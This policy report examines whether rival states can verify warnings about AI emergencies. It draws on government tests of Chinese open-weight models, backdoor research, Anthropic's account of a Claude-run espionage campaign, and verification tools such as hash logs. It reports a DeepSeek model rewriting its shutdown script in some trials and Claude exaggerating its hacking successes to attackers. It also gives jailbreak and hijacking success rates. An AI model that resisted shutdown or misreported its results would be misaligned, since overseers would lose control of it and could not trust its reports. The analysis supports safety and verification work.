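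CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. It thought the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. The last column of the table is this report's judgement.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Result | Could a rival repeat it? |
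|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser | 21.4 per cent, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview | Yes for GLM-5.2. No for Mythos Preview, which CAISI tested with some safeguards off |
| Refusing to write exploits, on 10 of those tasks | Never refused | Yes |
| Hijacking, with 31 publicly known attacks | No attack succeeded | In part: the attacks are public but the simulated office is private |
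| Refusing 30 malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak | Only with questions of its own |
| Refusing sensitive biology questions | Answered more, and in more detail, than American models | Only with questions of its own |

Even a public test does not give the same number each time. Two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on the same exploit benchmark in a joint British and American report. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A rival who repeats a test should therefore expect to confirm large differences but not small ones.

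UK AISI and CAISI's joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that benchmark. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been first to take over, in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

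### Findings and advice

When NIST published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Testers can check how often a model obeys a hidden instruction, but no test can confirm Lutnick's advice, because whether a company should avoid DeepSeek depends on what it wants the model for, what else it could use and what protection it can add. A model that is easy to hijack is a bad choice for an agent that reads strangers' emails and holds passwords. The same weakness matters much less if the model only summarises a firm's own documents on a computer with no internet connection.

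Nothing in the hijacking rate makes foreignness the problem, either. To a buyer in Brazil, OpenAI's models are foreign too.

The Trump administration also had an interest in the advice, because it wanted American models to win customers from DeepSeek, and worries about DeepSeek's security help with that. Bessent told Congress that more American open models were the key to pushing back against Chinese AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for security weaknesses in "adversary" systems. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, complained on its blog that this built the conclusion into the assignment, though it accepted that DeepSeek's weaknesses appeared genuine.

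This is a good reason to discount the advice, but not to dismiss results that anyone can test. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to disparage them. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

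Chinese commentators have often answered American accusations by attacking the motive behind them. When Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026, a researcher at a Chinese government institute told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the claims reflected American "anxiety" (*US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, 2026). Questioning the motive is reasonable when an accusation is made without evidence, but it would be a weak reply to CAISI's jailbreak figures, because a Chinese laboratory that thought them wrong could publish its own.

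### Whether China had noticed

In October 2026 Bessent said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent thought the incident in which Kimi sent Chinese data to Anthropic had helped change their minds.

Chinese officials had been discussing the matter for months. In July the authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The same month, President Xi called for openness in AI but also for countries to "strengthen risk awareness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, read this as a sign that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided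 how to balance them. A year before Bessent spoke, DeepSeek's researchers had warned in *Nature* that users could retrain a public model to remove its protections.

Some evidence supports Bessent. The July meetings also covered the theft of Chinese technology, so officials may have been thinking more about the models' value than their danger. DeepSeek did not publish a policy for managing severe risks until 3 December 2026. Bessent may therefore be right that concern grew during the year, but the claim that Beijing had not realised its models were powerful looks too strong.

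Bessent also said that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 84 per cent as high as Mythos Preview on a common programming test but only 37 per cent as high on writing exploits. The exploit score is more relevant to a warning about cyberattacks.

On 12 November Bessent claimed that attackers had used a Chinese model to switch off refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores. French authorities had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks. Yin (2026), in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, quoted a Chinese professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence, and International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim. China can use the published weights to test whether the model is capable of such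 an attack, but not whether the attackers used it, because they could have run a downloaded copy without leaving any record with its developer.

### Secret triggers and unfinished searches

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, so a tester can miss it. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has instructions to look for backdoors in rivals' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

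In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor.

Testers can't try every possible trigger. If a trigger were six words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 30 billion years. Having the weights helps somewhat, because researchers can look for suspicious patterns inside the model as well as in its answers. Anthropic researchers succeeded with this approach on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but they already knew what the backdoors did.

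The recipient of a warning about a backdoor can therefore verify it only if the sender has found the trigger. The recipient can then test the claim in minutes, for example by typing a phrase and checking whether the model writes insecure code. A warning that only says a model may contain a backdoor gives the recipient little reason to believe it, because a competitor could say the same about any model.

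CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary circumstances, but about 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Anyone with the weights can check this by repeating the comparison, though it would take hundreds of requests to tell the two rates apart. They can't determine from the weights whether somebody intended the effect. CrowdStrike thought it was more likely an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

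Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. CAISI and its predecessor's British partners ran early hijacking experiments on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. If a rival repeats a test and finds no problem, it may have used weaker attacks. A state that issues a warning can avoid this dispute by publishing an attack that works, although others can then use it. It is harder for a developer to show that its model is safe, because no number of failed attacks proves that none would succeed.

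Tests of refusal also understate the danger of deliberate misuse. CAISI only changed the prompts, but a criminal can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. The ease of jailbreaking R1-0528 should concern a careless business, but the danger from criminals depends on how capable the model is without its safeguards.

### Sharing a model that nobody can recall

The models pose two different hazards, and China and the United States share them differently. Hijacking harms whoever runs the model. Chinese companies use Chinese models heavily, so China probably has more to lose than the United States, although Americans use them too. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. A warning about hijacking is therefore useful to China even if the sender mainly wants to sell American models.

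Misuse harms people who have never run the model. GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, which many Chinese browsers also use. A criminal in a third country can download the model and attack either the United States or China. The two governments therefore have similar interests here, though the United States also gains if alarm about Chinese models drives customers to American ones.

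A developer cannot recall published weights, just as it cannot recall stolen ones. If it publishes a repaired version, the old one keeps working. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (刘, 2026) notes that the filters on DeepSeek's own service do not come with the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tested by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent with them.

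In response, DeepSeek's December policy requires separate approval before the company publishes a model's weights. The company will test each model without its external filters for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. If the model is weaker than the best open one, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. A stronger model needs an ethics committee's approval, and one that matches the closed leaders must also have a documented margin of safety.

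It is sensible to compare a new model with existing open ones, for the same reason that free alternatives can make a theft of weights matter less. But each stronger release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of modest steps could still lead to a dangerous model. DeepSeek also does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models. The United States could repeat the tests once the weights were public, but by then it would be too late to stop the release.

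The world can most easily check a warning about an open-weight model after the weights are published, but the warning can prevent the most harm before then. China can check sooner than other recipients because its developers have the weights from the start and it can order them to run a test. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their results on 23 July, which left Chinese officials four days to repeat the tests if they wanted to reconsider the release.

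## A misuse campaign: the espionage operation Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using the company's model Claude to break into organisations in several countries. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the investigation, because most of the evidence was in its customers' account records. By contrast, anyone who doubts an American test of a Chinese open-weight model can download the model and repeat the test.

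### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. On how it found the activity, it said only that the sustained nature of the attack had eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities. It called the group behind the operation GTG-1002.

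The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company believed this was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

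The 80 to 90 per cent figure appears to cover only running the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had done first. He thought the whole operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

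### Who could check which claim

The last column of the table is this report's judgement.

| Claim | Anthropic's account | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Each target, in its own logs |
| Use of AI | Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work | Anthropic alone |
| Origin | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" | Anthropic, and in part any agency or security firm that had tracked the same group |
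| Severity | The hackers stole private data | Each victim, for its own losses |
| Containment | Anthropic banned the accounts | Anthropic, for Claude. Each victim, for its own network |

A victim can tell from its logs that somebody got in and what they took, but not that an AI model was doing the work. Claude often made several requests a second, faster than any human hacker could, but ordinary automated tools are just as fast. Only Anthropic had the records of what the hackers asked Claude to do.

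Anthropic also needed the victims' evidence, because Claude often exaggerated its successes to the hackers. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who believed everything Claude wrote would have counted too many breaches. A foreign government had neither Anthropic's records nor the victims' logs, unless one of its own agencies was a target.

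Banning the accounts did not remove the hackers from the networks they had already entered, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. The hackers could also have switched to another company's model, where Anthropic could not see them.

### The complaint about evidence

When Anthropic reported the operation in November 2025, it published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that security researchers often publish so that other organisations can look for them in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Some critics called it "made up", according to a BleepingComputer article held in the AI Incident Database.

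Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack. But she said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. This answer is reasonable for the organisations that received the indicators, but it does not help others, which presumably include any Chinese company.

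Beaumont also said that the hackers' methods were familiar and that existing defences would detect them. If so, indicators would have added little to anyone's security, but they would still have let outsiders test Anthropic's account. Readers depended on the company even to correct its own mistakes. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and the next day corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A sceptic might have doubted the first figure, but had no records from which to work out the right one.

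The company has since released more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which gives network addresses and other indicators for several campaigns. One of these was a Russian espionage operation. Microsoft had reported on some of the same methods two months earlier, so readers could compare the two companies' evidence. No second company appears to have published such a report on the 2025 campaign.

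### Attribution and denial

Anthropic's report did not explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the evidence. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

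The working hours are weak evidence because several countries share China's time zone and anybody can keep Chinese office hours. The overlap with earlier groups, if real, is much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could build something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Their choice looks less odd now, because in 2026 Anthropic described several other users who had got around its ban on users in China. It linked them to Chinese state bodies, including a city's cyber police unit.

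A more serious difficulty is that an operation's skill is no longer reliable evidence that a state is behind it. In 2025 Anthropic described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Less than a year later it warned that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI now lets lone criminals run campaigns that used to need a team.

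An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose states once ran nine in ten operations at a certain level of skill, and investigators are ten times as likely to find a particular kind of overlap when a state is responsible. Investigators who blamed a state after finding that overlap would have been wrong in 1 case in 91. If criminals now run half of all operations at that level, investigators who blame a state on the same evidence would be wrong in 1 case in 11.

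On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Beijing had also dismissed the US Treasury's accusation that Chinese hackers were behind a breach as groundless, according to DW's *China slams claims of cyberattack on US Treasury* (2024). Wang (2025) reported the same response when the United States accused 12 Chinese nationals of hacking. The 2025 denial is therefore hardly evidence either way. But Lin's complaint about the lack of evidence was fair, and Western researchers were making it too.

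Others have since repeated Anthropic's attribution without adding to it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cited the company's report when it asked Anthropic to testify. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group, but nearly every line cites that same report. Anthropic's wording has varied. Its witness, Graham (2025), called the campaign "CCP-sponsored" on a form for Congress, while the company's 2026 report refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

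As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published its own evidence, and no victim appears to have come forward. Nobody has shown that the account was false. American agencies can publicly back a company's accusation, as they did in September with the advisory on distillation that The Washington Times (2026) reported. Their silence might mean that they have nothing to add or that they are protecting their sources. They took sixteen months to publish detailed evidence about WannaCry, and fewer than thirteen have passed since Anthropic's report.

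The claim that AI did most of the work is much easier to believe than it was in 2025, because later models have taken over whole simulated company networks without help, at least when nobody was defending them. But these results do not help to identify the hackers.

### When the recipient is the accused

If Anthropic's attribution is right, the Chinese state was the source of the danger and stood to gain from the stolen data, so it did not share the hazard. To Beijing, the report was then an accusation, much like telling a rival that its own spies have stolen a model's weights.

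China's Ministry of State Security had made a similar accusation a month earlier. According to Fortune (2025), it alleged that the US National Security Agency had used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" to attack the centre that keeps China's national time. If the allegation was true, Washington already knew about the attack and learned only that China had discovered it.

If Anthropic's attribution is wrong, Beijing could have learned from the accusation that somebody was imitating its hackers or that a contractor had acted without orders. But a public accusation gives officials a reason to deny everything before they investigate. The US government could have sent Beijing the network addresses privately and asked for help. Beijing could then have investigated if it was innocent, or stopped the operation without admitting anything if it was guilty, though in the second case it would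 also have learned what exposed its hackers.

Other audiences did share the danger, including the organisations the hackers had targeted, similar companies and agencies that might be next, and the governments responsible for protecting them. Other AI developers were also at risk, because the hackers could move to their models. Anthropic wrote its report for these readers. Most of them needed the indicators more than the attribution, since a bank has to remove an intruder from its network no matter who sent them.

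These readers had some reason to believe the central admission, because it embarrassed Anthropic to say that hackers had got past Claude's safeguards. But a report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers also advertises Claude, which weakens that reason. Anthropic had even less to lose by blaming China, because it had barred Chinese-owned firms from its services two months earlier and had few Chinese customers left to offend.

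### If the culprits were criminals

Two countries share the hazard if criminals are attacking both of them. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group that could fit this case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. They also reached systems at an airline that held records of tens of millions of passengers.

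In another case, they broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 access tokens, which work much like temporary passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

Anthropic did not name any Chinese victims, but suppose a Chinese manufacturer was one of the 200 customers and the US government passed Anthropic's findings to Beijing. The manufacturer could look for the intrusion in its own logs. Both governments would want the thefts to stop, and neither would gain much from exaggerating them. China still could not inspect Anthropic's account records, but it would have much less reason to suspect that the company had invented them.

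A rival state may not share the hazard even when the culprits are criminals, because some governments tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners. Anthropic also describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who demanded up to $2.5 million for stolen data and later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. If none of the victims was Russian, warning the Russian government would probably achieve little, even if the criminal lived in Russia.

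An actual case from the same report comes closer to a warning that Beijing could use. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them university students, who probably lived in Changsha, in southern China. They targeted about fifty organisations worldwide, but Anthropic says their hands-on intrusions were only against victims in China. An American company therefore had evidence of attacks on Chinese organisations by people the Chinese police could arrest. Anthropic says it banned accounts and added monitoring, but does not mention telling anyone in China.

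That warning would have been awkward to send because Anthropic classed the operation as espionage and found that some of the information the group collected matched state intelligence priorities. The students might have been criminals, state contractors or both. Chinese police might have welcomed their names, while Chinese intelligence officers might have wanted the matter dropped.

The evidence might also have caused offence. The News International (2026) reported that a Chinese regulator warned in July 2026 of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic described the feature as a measure against abuse. A month later, a social media account that often signals official thinking accused Claude of covert monitoring, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. If Washington had handed over a record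 of what people in Changsha typed into Claude, Beijing could have treated it as proof of that charge.

### If they were terrorists seeking a biological weapon

Suppose instead that terrorists are using a model to help make a contagious virus. No government could count on keeping the virus out, so almost every state would share the hazard. (A poison such as ricin does not spread between people, so it mainly endangers the country where the terrorists plan to use it.) Cheap-talk theory predicts that when states' interests are this close, even a claim nobody can check would carry a lot of information.

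The evidence would also be more secret. The nearest real examples are five biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 report. They involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, but it still withheld the names of their institutions and countries and many of the technical details. A government would withhold far more about a real plot. The account records might contain instructions for making the virus, and they would show how the developer spots dangerous questions. A leak would also alert the plotters that they were being watched.

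But the recipient could verify much of the warning without seeing the science. If the sender supplied a name, an address and the date laboratory equipment was delivered, police could search the building that day. They might still struggle to interpret what they found, because a vaccine researcher can own the same equipment and ask a model the same questions. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts connected with institutions of states it considers adversaries, and most were ordinary civilian science.

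The two governments may also disagree about who is a terrorist. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state security bureau had used Claude to write daily briefings that treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. Before sharing a list of suspects, an American official would have to consider what Beijing might do to an innocent person on it. The official would also have reason to distrust a list from Beijing. A warning about a stolen virus sample or a suspicious order avoids some of this difficulty, because the two governments do not have to agree on who is a terrorist.

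### A channel that leaves out the culprit

Elmgren and Koh would exclude from the US-China channel any incident clearly attributed to a state, which rules out the 2025 campaign as Anthropic described it. Gomez and colleagues left the culprit's intentions out of their criteria because, they argued, assessors can rarely establish intent early on and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. The international health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

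The channel could still carry a version of the 2025 warning that named no culprit. The sender would list the kinds of organisation attacked, the dates, the indicators and the model the hackers used. Engineers could search for the intruders and remove them just as well without knowing who sent them.

The recipient would find it harder to judge what might happen next, because the same intrusion can be a nuisance or a grave threat depending on who is responsible. A criminal who has copied a power company's files will probably try to sell them, while a foreign military may keep its access for use in a war. The police would also have nobody to arrest. In the terrorist case, a warning without names or places would be almost useless.

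This report therefore suggests excluding only claims that a government is responsible, and allowing the names of people and places. Chinese police can check a claim such as "Two students at this university entered these companies' systems", but Beijing will deny "Your ministry told them to" whether or not it is true. The sender can leave out the accusation and still give the recipient most of what it needs. Beijing might accept such a rule, since the post that Deccan Chronicle reported called for the two sides to jointly draw a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and technological competition.

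If the channel excluded incidents clearly attributed to a state, Beijing could also infer from a notice that Washington had not firmly blamed China. That would be useful reassurance in the first hours of an emergency, although Beijing could not verify it.

The main harm comes when the US government is confident that the Chinese state is behind an attack and is wrong. It would then send nothing through the channel, and the Chinese government, which might have been able to find the real culprits on its own territory, would not see the evidence until the US made a public accusation. Such mistakes are likely to become more common as criminals' attacks become harder to distinguish from states' attacks.

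## Where the cases fall and what would move them

Whether a warning about a misuse campaign describes a common danger or makes an accusation depends on who ran the campaign, which a foreign government can seldom check. For the other kinds of emergency, different facts are hard to check. The table compares all six kinds for a warning between rival states. The classification is this report's own and draws on the cases in the earlier sections. In the rows on closed and open-weight models, "occurrence" means that the model has the dangerous ability or weakness, since a capability is not an event. For a closed model, "origin" means that the model produced its results without human help.

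| Emergency | Occurrence verifiable? | Origin verifiable? | Severity verifiable? | Containment verifiable? | Hazard shared? | Theory that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent in foreign systems | Yes, in the recipient's logs | In part: whose agent, but not why it came | Mostly | No, as regards the sender's agents | Little in the break-in, more in its cause | Disclosure for the break-in, costly signals for purpose and containment |
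| Theft of weights | Rarely, unless a copy appears in public | No | In part if the model is on sale, otherwise no | No | Strongly if criminals have the copy, not at all if the recipient does | Cheap talk about criminals, bargaining and deterrence if the recipient is a suspect |
| Self-replicating system | Yes, once a copy reaches the recipient | In part: which model, but not who released it | Mostly, from a captured copy | Only in the recipient's own networks | Strongly | Cheap talk at first, disclosure once a copy arrives |
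| Capability in a closed model | In part, from repaired flaws | No | No, without access | No | In part, and less while only one side can prepare | Cheap talk with a bias of unknown direction, and costly signals |
| Danger in an open-weight model | Yes, by repeating the test | In part: who published it, but not whether a flaw is deliberate | Yes, for most abilities | Yes: nobody can recall the copies | Strongly for misuse | Disclosure for the tests, cheap talk for the advice |
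| Misuse campaign | Yes, by each victim | Seldom | In part: each victim knows its own losses | No | Not at all if the recipient is the culprit, almost fully if terrorists want a contagious virus | Disclosure for the intrusions, then cheap talk or bargaining, depending on the culprit |

### What the recipient can usually check

A recipient can usually confirm that something happened: it can do so in four of the six rows and partly for a closed model, but a silent theft of weights leaves it almost nothing to examine. It can't fully confirm origin in any row, because traces identify machines and models better than they identify people or intentions. Containment is even harder to confirm. The recipient can settle it only for an open-weight model, because nobody can contain one.

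The recipient of a warning can confirm an outbreak by finding one infected computer, possibly one of its own. But no search can prove that every copy has stopped running, because a single copy on any computer in the world would make that claim false.

How much of a warning the recipient can check depends more on where the evidence is than on how serious the emergency is. A government could prove a minor weakness in a public model to its rival in an afternoon, but might never prove that someone had stolen a far more dangerous one.

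Whether the hazard is shared can vary as much within a row as between rows. This is a problem for a recipient that can't verify a warning and has to judge it by the sender's motives. In cases of theft and misuse, those motives depend on who the culprit is, which is one of the claims the recipient can't verify.

### Whether cheap-talk theory fits a whole warning

Readers can use the table to test the hypothesis that cheap-talk theory usually applies to only parts of a warning. The theory applies to a claim if the recipient can't verify it in time, the sender loses nothing by making it, and the two sides' interests partly overlap.

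The hypothesis mostly holds. With an intruding agent, a closed model or a misuse campaign, the recipient can confirm part of the warning, and cheap-talk theory applies at most to the rest. There are exceptions in both directions. For an open-weight model, the theory covers little except the sender's advice about whether to use it. But in the first hours of an outbreak, or after criminals have silently stolen an unreleased model, the recipient may be unable to check any of the four claims. In that case, the theory covers the whole message except admissions that hurt the sender. If the recipient is the suspect, it covers none of the message, because the two sides' interests are opposed.

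This is a weak test, because the six kinds of emergency and the entries in the cells come from the same report. Somebody who counted every "in part" as a "no" would classify warnings about more of these emergencies as cheap talk. A better test would be to give real notices to engineers in several countries and ask what they could confirm within a day.

The parts of a warning also affect one another, so confirming that an event occurred can make the recipient both more trusting and more alarmed. Suppose a state receives a notice that one of its rival's agents has entered a server by accident. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the notice is honest, a 40 per cent chance that it is a hoax, and a 10 per cent chance that the rival is disguising a deliberate attack. Then an engineer finds the file named in the notice, which rules out a hoax because a hoaxer could not have known about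 the file. The chance that the notice is honest rises to 83 per cent, and the chance of a deliberate attack rises to 17 per cent.

### Proof that endangers the state that gives it

A sender could make far more of its warning verifiable by opening its laboratories and data centres to the recipient. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom grant this kind of access. Agreements to limit weapons could save both rivals money, but they are rare because inspections that could prove a state is complying can often also show its rival how to defeat it.

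In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches for it. An agreement works only if detection is likely enough to deter cheating. But greater openness also gives the watching state more military information, and beyond some point it would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if reassuring the watching state takes more openness than the other can safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and however strong the temptation to cheat.

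Their starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

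Those officials reasoned like the buyers in the unravelling argument, who take silence as a sign of bad news. The inference fails when the evidence that would clear a state is hard to show without exposing secrets it has other reasons to protect. A government that refuses to open a data centre after an AI accident might be hiding the agent or protecting military work on the same computers. A rival should therefore read little into a refusal unless the sender could have shown the evidence without revealing much else.

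The secret that an inspection would expose may also be a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Allies and customers could similarly learn from an AI laboratory's logs how long its staff failed to notice an intruder.

AI is a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look unlike civilian ships. The great powers limited warships in the 1920s and relied on spies and newspapers to expose cheating. Model weights can't be seen from outside, and the same chips can work for a bank and an army on the same day. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma this creates for states, which may want to restrain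 military competition without giving up the civilian benefits of dual-use technologies.

Better instruments can help with verification. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower ones. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Ideally, proof of an AI emergency would likewise settle one question without revealing anything else.

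### Five ways to make a claim verifiable

The simplest way to prove a warning is to share a sample of the agent. Security firms already exchange copies of malicious programs, and a recipient with a working copy of an agent can test what it does, which helps most in judging how severe the threat is. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the sender gives away only the software around the model. If it runs on a closed model, a complete sample includes the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret. The sender could share only the surrounding software, but that would show what the agent was told to do, not how well it could do it. A dishonest sender could also supply a weakened copy, so a copy that the recipient captured itself is better evidence.

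Records that nobody can edit undetected would help establish origin. Each entry in such a log includes a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later hash. If the developer publishes the newest hash every hour, it can't change earlier entries without getting caught. A related structure, the Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one entry from a log of a million and prove with only 20 hashes that it belongs there. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent security certificates. The hashes reveal little beyond how often the developer updates the log, but each entry it discloses reveals what its staff or systems were doing.

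The technique works today, but a log must be running before the emergency starts. The technique can prove that nobody has changed an entry since its hash was published, but not that the entry was true or complete. A developer that wanted to hide an attack could leave it out of the log.

A cryptographic commitment applies the same idea to a single document. Anthropic sealed its reports of unrepaired flaws with the hash function SHA-3, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026). A government could seal its full account of an accident in the first hour and open it a month later. This would stop it from changing its story and reveal almost no secrets at first, but the recipient would have nothing to act on until then. A short document needs a long random number added before sealing, or a rival could hash every likely version and see which one matched.

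Advances in AI may weaken some of these tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and neither HAWK nor AES is a hash function. But a seal that has to last for years would be safer with two unrelated hash functions, since a forger would have to defeat both with the same false document.

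Another option is for a body that both states accept to test the dangerous model and tell the recipient only the result. Such testing already works, as the UK's AISI has shown with American models, but Washington and Beijing do not appear to have agreed on anyone to do it. The testers would learn the model's secrets, and Coe and Vaynman say a state might refuse because the testers may favour its rival or because its rival may have spies among them, as Iraq's did.

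The two governments could instead build the test together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that research on verification and on shared protocols may suit rivals particularly well. It cites American and Soviet scientists' joint work on verifying nuclear agreements. It also cites the United States' decision in the early 1960s to give the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons would be harder to share, because the questions themselves are sensitive. One side might also hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment.

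Finally, the hardware could report what it ran. The main source on this is Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Some chips already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. A rival could use it to test a closed model without getting the weights, and to check that the model is the same one the developer uses elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

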